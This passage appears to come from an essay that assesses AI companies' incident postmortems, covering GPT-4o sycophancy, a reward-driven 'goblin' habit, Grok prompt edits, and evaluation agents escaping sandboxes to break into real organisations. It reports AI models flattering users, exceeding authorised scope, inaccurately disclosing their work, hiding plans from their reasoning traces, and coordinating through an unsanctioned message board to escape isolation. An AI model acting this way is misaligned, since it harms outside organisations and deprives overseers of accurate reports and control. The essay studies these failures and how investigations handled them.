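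### The postmortems against the eight norms

| Norm | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers set beforehand | None stated | None stated |
| Dated timeline, and who knew what | Dates and traffic shares for each fault; little on who knew | Dates for each change and reversal; nothing on Laurenzo's report or the turns without reasoning |
| Causes past the last person's act | Thorough on the code | Thorough on the code, silent on the pressure to save computing |
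| Why the checks missed it | Strong | Strong on the bug and the length limit |
| Fixes with owners and dates | Three promises, no owners or dates | More specific promises, no owners or dates |
| Wide publication | Public, five days after the last mitigations | Public, three days after the last fix and seven weeks after the first change |
| Nobody punished for an honest error | Names no culprit | Names no culprit |
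| Independent investigators with preserved evidence | None | None, though users had their own transcripts |

The two accounts are best on the technical causes and the missed checks. Few readers could have worked out the history of the compiler workaround without Anthropic's help, and the company was not obliged to explain how many reviews its caching bug had passed. In 2025 it said that it does not usually share this much detail, but that the scope and complexity of the faults justified it. So it decided after the event whether to write a public postmortem, a practice that Google's preset triggers are meant to prevent.

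As designed, each of the three 2026 changes would have saved computing, although Anthropic believes the caching bug increased it. Laurenzo calculated that her March usage would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's prices for the same models, while she paid $400 for her subscription. *The Claude Code Nerf* argues that any company selling a fixed-price subscription will eventually lower quality for its heaviest users without telling them. The incentive is real, but the argument doesn't show that it drove these decisions, and a longer wait or a smaller allowance would also have annoyed users. Still, Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Anthropic's engineers do not discuss whether that pressure affected what the company chose to release, which an investigator at Überlingen would have asked.

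The lack of owners and dates matters most to readers who want to check the fixes later. A public document may reasonably leave out employees' names, and Anthropic may track the work internally, but an outsider can't tell when a promise to run "a broad suite" of evaluations has been met. A version closer to Google's standard would commit the Claude Code team to a specific test and a start date. From that date, the team would block any release in which a session resumed after an hour idle no longer has its earlier reasoning five turns later.

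Anthropic appears not to have published a progress report on either set of promises by the end of November 2026, though it seems to have done some related work. Willison has since noted that the Claude Code system prompt shrank by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can make the latest models' results worse, which fits the ablation result on the length limit. Apart from the break-ins during Anthropic's model evaluations, the latest incident on record is an ordinary outage on 27 November. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported elevated errors at 10:34 and a fix at 10:40, but did not name the cause.

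## What can a company establish when the failure came from training?

Anthropic's engineers could find the Claude Code caching bug by reading code, and they fixed it without changing the model. OpenAI had no faulty line of code to look for in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic, so that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty. Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fed their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and some had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, a use that had not been one of OpenAI's main concerns.

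### From rollout to rollback

The company explained itself twice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short post from the week of the rollback, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a much longer one. Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update. |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users. |
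| Sunday 27 April | After two days of watching usage and feedback, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as they expected. Late that night they change the system prompt, which removes much of the effect. |
| Monday 28 April | Engineers start restoring the earlier version. They take about 24 hours, to keep the service stable. |
| Later that week | OpenAI publishes the short post. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the long post. |

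The quick rollback showed that the cause lay somewhere in the update, because the earlier version gave more balanced answers. But the rollback undid every change at once, so it couldn't show which ones mattered.

### How a thumbs-up could lead to flattery

In the short post, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. In the long post, it gave a fuller explanation, starting with how it built the five major GPT-4o updates it had released since May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small post-training changes separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model.

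During training, several reward signals scored answers on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users liked them, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The resulting model depends on these signals and on how much weight each one has.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

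An invented example shows how this can happen even when every change has passed its own test. Suppose the total reward is

R = (1 − w) · P + w · U,

where P is the score from the primary signal, U is the score from user feedback, and w is the weight on user feedback. Suppose also that P scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while U scores it three points above. The flattering answer's advantage is then 3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1, which is positive once w passes 0.25. If w starts at 0.20, frank answers win by 0.20. A change that raises w to 0.24 leaves them ahead by 0.04, and so does another change of the same size on its own. With both changes, w is 0.28 and flattery wins by 0.12, so training makes flattery more common. OpenAI published neither its weights nor its scores, so nobody outside can say how close this is to what happened.

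OpenAI was cautious about its explanation, calling it an "early assessment" and writing that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. In the short post, it had been more definite, attributing the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company seems to have become less certain after examining more of the update, as one would expect from an honest inquiry into changes that interact.

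The long post gives no ablation results, such as a comparison with an update trained without the thumbs signal. A week was probably too short to produce them, so "early assessment" was a fair label on 2 May. The company appears not to have published a later assessment. It has established that the update caused the flattery, but the role of the thumbs signal remains a plausible hypothesis.

### The launch decision

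OpenAI's account of why its checks missed the problem is better supported, because it could draw on its own records and memory. Before the release it ran offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

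OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations the company used to decide on releases measured it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The A/B test could not make up for this. A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Training had partly rewarded the model for thumbs-up clicks, so if it had learned to win them by flattering people, those clicks would have appeared as an improvement in the test. Passing a test that uses the same measure as the reward signal is weak evidence that the signal is sound.

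Before launching each new model, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers reported that the updated model "felt" slightly off. The testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

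The testers' doubts are the most valuable admission in the post. Outsiders could see the flattery but not the doubts, and OpenAI could have left them out because a plaintiff's lawyer might quote them. The account also meets Allspaw's standard in one respect by showing why launching seemed reasonable to people who had encouraging numbers and only vague objections. It leaves out how many testers had doubts, who weighed those doubts, and whether a deadline mattered. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a new rule would have changed the decision.

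Commentators disagreed about how much the long post explained. Willison (2025), who had called the short post "relatively thin", wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the long one reminded him of a good outage postmortem. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was glad the company had plainly admitted it had no evaluation for sycophancy, and hoped it would write one for every goal in the Model Spec.

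Others wanted more about the training. Ryan Lowe, who also used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the post but considered any use of thumbs-up data in training risky. John Pressman, who writes about language models, thought the post gave too little detail to judge whether the episode was a slip in deployment or something far worse. OpenAI described its release process in detail, which satisfied the readers who cared most about that, but it said much less about the training run.

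### What OpenAI promised

The long post ends with a list of changes. OpenAI undertook

- to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it;
- to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- to add, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model first;
- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and include sycophancy in the evaluations it runs before release;
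- to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over imperfect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." This promise directly addresses the mistake in April, but OpenAI did not say how strong the doubts had to be or who could insist on them.

Nearly all these actions would help OpenAI detect the next sycophantic model sooner or limit how many people it reaches. Google's engineers would also ask for an action that prevents such a model. OpenAI came closest to that in the short post, where it said it was refining its training techniques and revising its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither change is specific enough for an outsider to check, and the company did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

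In the short post, OpenAI also promised users a choice of several default personalities. It later offered this choice, and one of the personalities led to another trained habit, whose origin OpenAI traced much more precisely.

### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This was a nuisance at worst, but investigators faced the same difficulty as with the flattery, because the habit had developed gradually and no evaluation score had dropped.

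After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a larger increase, and the company investigated again.

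The evidence then built up in four steps:

1. **Where the goblins were.** ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.
2. **What the reward favoured.** OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task from reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets.
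3. **How the habit spread.** OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt.
4. **How it reached later models.** OpenAI reuses some of its models' own answers as examples for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many with goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the frogs were legitimate.

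In response, OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which supports the idea that the habit had spread through the training data. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid the subject.

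This is much better evidence than the company gave for sycophancy. Comparing two answers to the same task shows what a reward favours without training another model. The evidence is still short of an ablation, because OpenAI did not report on a model trained without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also acknowledged that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The explanation is convincing mainly because the separate pieces of evidence all point to the same reward.

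A similar audit could have tested the sycophancy hypothesis, even before training. Staff could have written a frank answer and a flattering answer to each of a few thousand questions, scored both with the old and new combinations of rewards, and counted how often the flattering answer scored higher. Flattery is harder to identify than mentions of goblins, which a program can count, because it needs an agreed rubric. But the task is manageable for a behaviour that the Model Spec already described.

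The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* treated the episode as a sign of a deeper problem in AI training. That seems right, because cheating on coding tasks led to wider misconduct in the reward-hacking experiments. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), by outside researchers, uses goblins as one of its test cases for how trained habits carry over between prompts.

### The two accounts against the eight norms

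| Norm | Sycophancy, May 2025 | Goblins, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers set beforehand | None stated | None stated |
| Dated timeline, and who knew what | Days for the release and rollback; no date for the testers' doubts or the launch decision | Months and model versions |
| Causes past the last person's act | Several training changes suggested, none tested separately | Traced to one reward and the reuse of answers |
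| Why the checks missed it | Strong | Little beyond the lack of any warning from evaluations or training metrics |
| Fixes with owners and dates | Promises without owners or dates | Three fixes already made, with a month for one of them |
| Wide publication | Public, four days after the rollback began | Public, about five months after the first clear sign |
| Nobody punished for an honest error | Names no culprit | Names no culprit |
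| Independent investigators with preserved evidence | None | None |

In its 2025 account, OpenAI explained how a bad model got through its checks but only guessed at what had made it bad. In its 2026 account, it traced the cause but didn't explain why nobody had audited the Nerdy reward before using it.

The timing of the goblin account also suggests that OpenAI had no preset trigger for publishing. Roth reported for The Verge that the account followed a Wired article revealing the instruction that told Codex not to mention goblins. OpenAI had found the cause some weeks earlier and might have published anyway, but press attention may have contributed to the decision.

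Users could document the flattery and the goblins, but they could not test OpenAI's explanation of either. Claude Code's users could analyse their own transcripts, but the decisive records for a trained habit are the reward scores and training examples, which stay inside the company.

### Did behaviour problems block later launches?

OpenAI included sycophancy scores in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. But three months later, users were again the ones who noticed that a new model's manner was wrong, when they complained about GPT-5.1.

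OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the 6 August update to ChatGPT's everyday models, shows how the company handled conflicting test results. Its table of contents lists no section on sycophancy, but the card covers a related risk, emotional reliance, using simulated conversations with users who try to draw out bad replies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on that test, against 0.989 for the model it replaced, and OpenAI treated the two scores as comparable. On self-harm, the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a drop OpenAI acknowledged was statistically significant. The share of replies that broke its policy roughly tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%.

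OpenAI released the model anyway. Tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on these subjects, and the company promised to investigate the disparity after launch. In April 2025 it had also released a model despite a warning, after a reassuring result from live use. The August decision was easier to defend, because the live tests looked for harmful replies as well as signs that people liked the model, the simulated conversations are deliberately hard, and the new score was better than that of the version released in May. But OpenAI had promised to block launches on imperfect evidence even when live tests looked good, so it could reasonably have investigated first.

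Agents raised a similar problem that summer. In the system card for the original GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported that the models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. It released those models too. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company became stricter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes new alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends. Models in the Astra class had to pass these evaluations before staff could use the models widely as coding agents.

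OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its chain of thought, which makes failures harder to observe.

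The clearest case of a blocked launch came with the next version. On 28 September 2026, the same day as a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it told users about its work.

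OpenAI had promised this in 2025. Its list of behaviours that could block a launch included deception and reliability, and it gave up a planned release over them. It is harder to say whether it did so because of the promise or because of the events of the summer. Regulators and the public were by then watching the company closely, and an agent that exceeds its authority can do more visible damage than a flattering chatbot. OpenAI has not published the threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and it had released GPT-5.6 with a known increase in overreach, so readers can't tell whether the newer model was much worse or the standard had risen.

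The cause of the regression is also unknown. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. It also reports that Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewarded persistence may also have rewarded carrying on without permission. That would fit the pattern of the flattery and the goblins, but it is a guess until somebody tests it, for instance by auditing the rewards as OpenAI did for "goblin".

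OpenAI said it would investigate. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explains why the company had held back GPT-6.1 but gives no cause for the regression. As of early December, OpenAI appears not to have published one.

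## Whom do AI companies blame when a model fails?

OpenAI blamed no one for the flattery or the goblins, and Anthropic blamed no one for the faults in its software. Other companies, in accounts from 2025 and 2026, blamed an employee, a contractor, their users, the model or their own process. Whom or what a company blames tends to limit what it then fixes.

### An employee from OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, about a week after the release of Grok 3, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he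 wrote that an employee had pushed the change thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." In another post he said that this person had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." VentureBeat, which reproduced the post, called the employee a new hire.

Babuschkin was describing an honest error. Every company has staff who haven't absorbed its culture yet, so by his own account another recent hire could have done the same. Reason's substitution test would clear the employee but leave open why the system allowed the change. xAI had a code review, but Babuschkin said the reviewers missed the change, eWeek reports. According to The Decoder (2025), they missed it before a larger update went live. In the posts these outlets quote, he doesn't explain how reviewers overlooked a plain English sentence about the company's owner.

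xAI removed the line once users had pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users read its prompts. Openness did help, since nobody outside could have found the line in a hidden prompt. But users can only catch a bad instruction after the chatbot has started following it, and Babuschkin appears to have announced no new step between an employee's edit and the live product.

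### An edit without an author

On 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what users asked, including when one wanted a baseball player's statistics. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values.

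xAI also admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised additional checks so that employees could no longer change the prompt without a review. It has since posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, according to The Decoder (2025). These are better remedies than February's, because they change what the tools allow and don't depend on a new hire's attitude. If xAI had asked in February how one person's edit could reach the live chatbot, it might have adopted them three months sooner.

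xAI's wording has the opposite fault to Babuschkin's. "Was made" has no subject, so readers don't learn whether the person who edited the prompt knew about the review, whether a manager had asked for the change, or whether staff often skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Just culture would treat a bad habit picked up from the team very differently from a deliberate evasion of the review to spread a political message. xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. It could have described the person's role, access and instructions without giving a name.

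### An apology that blamed the code

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Late that Friday the Grok account apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. This time xAI blamed software. It said the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", independent of the underlying language model, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update was active for 16 hours and contained deprecated code (code that engineers intend to retire), which made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering.

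The Grok account also published some evidence, describing "multiple ablations and experiments" that traced the behaviour to three lines of instructions (quoted in Willison, 2025). One line described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people. The other two were to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. As a result, Grok went along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. xAI removed the deprecated code and, in its words, "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse" (Maginative, 2025).

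This is the best of xAI's three accounts as an explanation of cause. But "independent of the underlying language model" only describes where the change was made. None of the three lines mentions Hitler, so the weights must have made such replies likely once the lines were in place. Engineers could measure how much the weights contributed by giving the same lines to another model and comparing the rates of hateful replies. The passage Willison quotes contains no such rates.

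It is also unclear what happened to the checks that xAI had promised in May. Reviewers may have approved the three lines, or the lines may have come in with old code that the review didn't cover. Either way, controlling who may edit a prompt doesn't show how the chatbot will behave with the new wording. To find that out, xAI needed to test the new prompt before release, for example by running it on a few hundred hostile threads.

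Musk told X users that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which puts some of the responsibility on the people writing the prompts. Some users probably did provoke it, but a chatbot that replies to strangers on a social network will receive hostile posts every day, so its developer has to treat them as normal operating conditions.

### One contractor, several breaches

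In 2026, several companies had to explain nearly the same failure within two months. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards off to measure its full ability. The model has to break into a simulated company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security firm that builds such simulations for the leading AI companies, had left internet access open in some of the simulations. A few models reached the internet and broke into real organisations, in several cases because the fictional target shared its name with a real company.

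After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations in six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which it named as Irregular. It listed measures that either company could have taken, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs in real time and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic's prompt had also told Claude that it had no internet access, which gave the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the simulation.

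A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more critical of the company. It said that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that a company-wide security drive begun in April had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." In July Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By the end of August it was describing both an operational failure and two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model may interpret signs of the real internet in a way that preserves its belief that it is in a simulation, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task.

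Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training environments had contributed to the incidents, and it traced those flaws to organisational causes. By spring 2026 it had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. In response, Anthropic tightened the criteria for dismissing warnings and worked to make the warnings more precise. Its engineers had not addressed this kind of pressure in the Claude Code postmortem.

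Meta confirmed a case of its own on 5 August. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a spokesperson said that a "misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses," had let one of Meta's models onto the internet. The model had then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta wouldn't give NPR (2026) any more details about what its model did. It told Fortune that it was still investigating and would issue "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026). A short first notice is reasonable, but aviation investigators keep theirs to the facts, whereas Meta assigned fault to its contractor before it had finished investigating.

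Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, after the Wall Street Journal reported the incidents. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Google had contacted the companies and that its "training partner" had since changed how it runs its tests (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular confirmed that it was the partner. Google said it hadn't published anything earlier because its safety measures had worked (Financial Express, *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*).

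| Company and date | Named Irregular? | Where it put the fault | Lapses of its own that it admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Yes | A misunderstanding between the two companies and several missed checks | Unverified internet access, no real-time monitoring, thin review of transcripts |
| Anthropic, 31 August | No, "third-party" environment | Its own operational security and the model's behaviour | A single layer of defence, neglect of outside evaluations, wrongly dismissed warnings |
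| Meta, 5 August | Yes | A misconfiguration by Irregular | None in its first statement |
| Google, 18 September | No, "our training partner" | The partner's testing processes | None in the statements that news reports quote |

Google's triggers for a postmortem include monitoring failures, so the company may have written one internally about Gemini. Other companies using the same contractor could have learned from it too.

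In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular attributed the clash between a fictional company's name and a real domain to "human oversight" and said that its staff normally check for such clashes. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three explanations in the post: staff had missed the domain, the domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after a test is designed. More than one of these could be true, but Woodward is right that Irregular should have said which ones applied. One of Irregular's remedies, rechecking names before every run, would directly address only the problem of new domains.

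Woodward also criticised the lack of dates and named owners for the fixes, and said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular did not give a count of the breaches. It wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google's cases were still secret. Irregular later said it had told the relevant labs about the problem in late July, so it presumably knew about Google's cases when it wrote the post.

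### Would the next contractor have done the same?

Meta's sentence about Irregular is probably accurate, but the substitution test shows how little it explains. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run a set of tests involving thousands of simulations, but doesn't discuss whether this schedule affected its checks. Another contractor with the same deadline might also have missed an obscure domain name.

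The AI companies and Irregular may not have agreed on what a correct set-up was. A source told Sabin that they weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how tests that typically used the internet should run. Irregular itself says that a realistic test sometimes needs controlled internet access. If the source is right, part of what Meta called a misconfiguration was a setting that nobody had clearly decided in advance, and a company that only changed contractors would face the same ambiguity with the next one.

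Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all used Irregular's simulations, and none appears to have noticed a breach before Anthropic's search in July. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the companies had not been monitoring their models in real time. If all four customers missed the same problem, an investigator would learn more from the arrangement they shared than from any one company's mistakes.

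Irregular says monitoring failed because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, and the breaches happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. These conditions do make a breach hard to find by reading transcripts, but they are a weaker excuse when the network is supposed to be sealed. An alarm then only has to detect traffic leaving the network, without judging whether the attack looks legitimate. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor network activity throughout.

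Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta in August that misconfigurations with partners were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high." Representative Casar's office asked Anthropic whether it had verified the integrity of Irregular's environment and whether anyone had warned it of the risk. It later complained that Anthropic had not answered when asked whether anyone at either company had seen anomalous activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic had written that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until then, but somebody could have seen odd traffic without understanding it. A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, which is also why the dead phone lines at Überlingen mattered.

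On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this case can't be blamed on Irregular. A company that had fixed only its contractor's settings would have been unprepared for it.

### When the model gets the blame, or the credit

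Adkins said of Gemini, "In all three of these instances, the model stopped." Google treated this as evidence that its safety training had worked and as a reason not to publish. Stopping was clearly better than continuing, but Gemini had already entered the companies' systems. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Adkins also said that the model had believed the sites it reached were part of its test. That helps explain why it attacked them, but doesn't establish whether Google had checked the test environment beforehand.

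Investigators can apply the substitution test to a model by putting another model in the same situation. Models from several developers made the same initial mistake in Irregular's simulations, which suggests that the prompts, the shared names and the open connection explain most of it. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but it didn't stop in any of them. A newer Anthropic research model and Gemini did stop. Since the situation was similar, this difference in later behaviour is more likely to come from training.

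Anthropic warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and each involved a different scenario. The evidence that a model "recognised" a real target comes largely from its written reasoning, which can be incomplete. Anthropic said it was rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment, which is a much stronger test. Its later assessment of these and other incidents found no single root cause.

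Anthropic's new rules for its partners show the benefit of asking how a model's situation led to its action. Under these rules, prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access", which may be false. Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another route. Both rules would help with any developer's model. An investigator who accepted "the model decided" as the explanation would have had no reason to write them and could only have recommended more training.

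### How companies treat their own staff

Anthropic's July account contains the most direct statement about internal practice in any of these cases. Anthropic said that many factors had contributed but that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." The statement is generous to a contractor, but it doesn't cover how managers treat an engineer who forgets to check a setting. The August account comes closer. In it, Anthropic described how reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings, without naming them, and said it had changed the criteria they work by. Google's engineers would recognise the method, but readers of a public post can't tell whether the reviewers' managers marked them down at the next appraisal.

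Public statements are weak evidence of whom a company blames. Companies usually have practical reasons to leave out names, such as privacy and the risk of a dispute with an employee, so a statement that names no one is compatible with a quiet dismissal. The people who write the statement may also have had no say in any discipline. Frameworks and job descriptions are weak evidence too. A job advertisement that asks for experience with blameless postmortems shows that the company values the skill, and a policy may promise fair treatment, but neither shows what happened to the last person who made a serious mistake. In J. Paul Reed's example, staff learned how safe it was to be candid from the weekly meeting with a senior vice president, whatever the company said about its postmortems.

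Blaming somebody in public is itself a penalty, so Babuschkin's posts are better evidence about xAI than Anthropic's phrase is about Anthropic, although they are evidence about only one manager on one weekend. He seems to have been more annoyed than vindictive. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes him as wishing that the employee had talked to him first. But a colleague who read those posts and later found a mistake in her own prompt change would have had a reason to fix it quietly.

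Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and planned to provide all the transcripts and access to the relevant models. METR had not listed a review of the July incidents among its publications by 23 November 2026. The transcripts and models would give METR little information about how managers treat staff. A company that wanted outsiders to believe in its blameless culture could publish the rule it uses to separate honest errors from misconduct, say who applies it, and report how many mistakes its staff disclosed themselves. NASA already publishes the number of reports it receives from aviation each month.

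## How was the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion investigated?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had outside researchers in its offices nine days after it discovered what its agents had done. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report and the researchers published their own 91-page report. Together, the reports contain far more about the agents than about the people responsible for watching them. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review of its own, smaller break-ins.

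### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI traces the trouble back to training runs in May. Some tasks depended on files that the agents had no way to reach. One agent left a note asking for a missing file on an internal server, which OpenAI had set up to supply its agents with software. Other agents found the note and added their own, until the server held what OpenAI calls a message board, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. By 26 May some of them had also reached the internet. Staff came across the problem several times before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July:

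| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules forbade | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving around the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
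| 5 July | The server had crashed, and responders found that someone or something had administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, preserved its storage and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt server was running, with the known weaknesses closed | They resumed the hacking evaluations |

Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet by a different route and had started a new message board.

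The responders on 27 June correctly identified the first message board. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July neither the board's existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response," so the responders' findings apparently had not reached them. Before TWA Flight 514, a warning had also failed to reach the people who needed it, but it was held by another airline, while OpenAI's responders and leaders worked for the same company.

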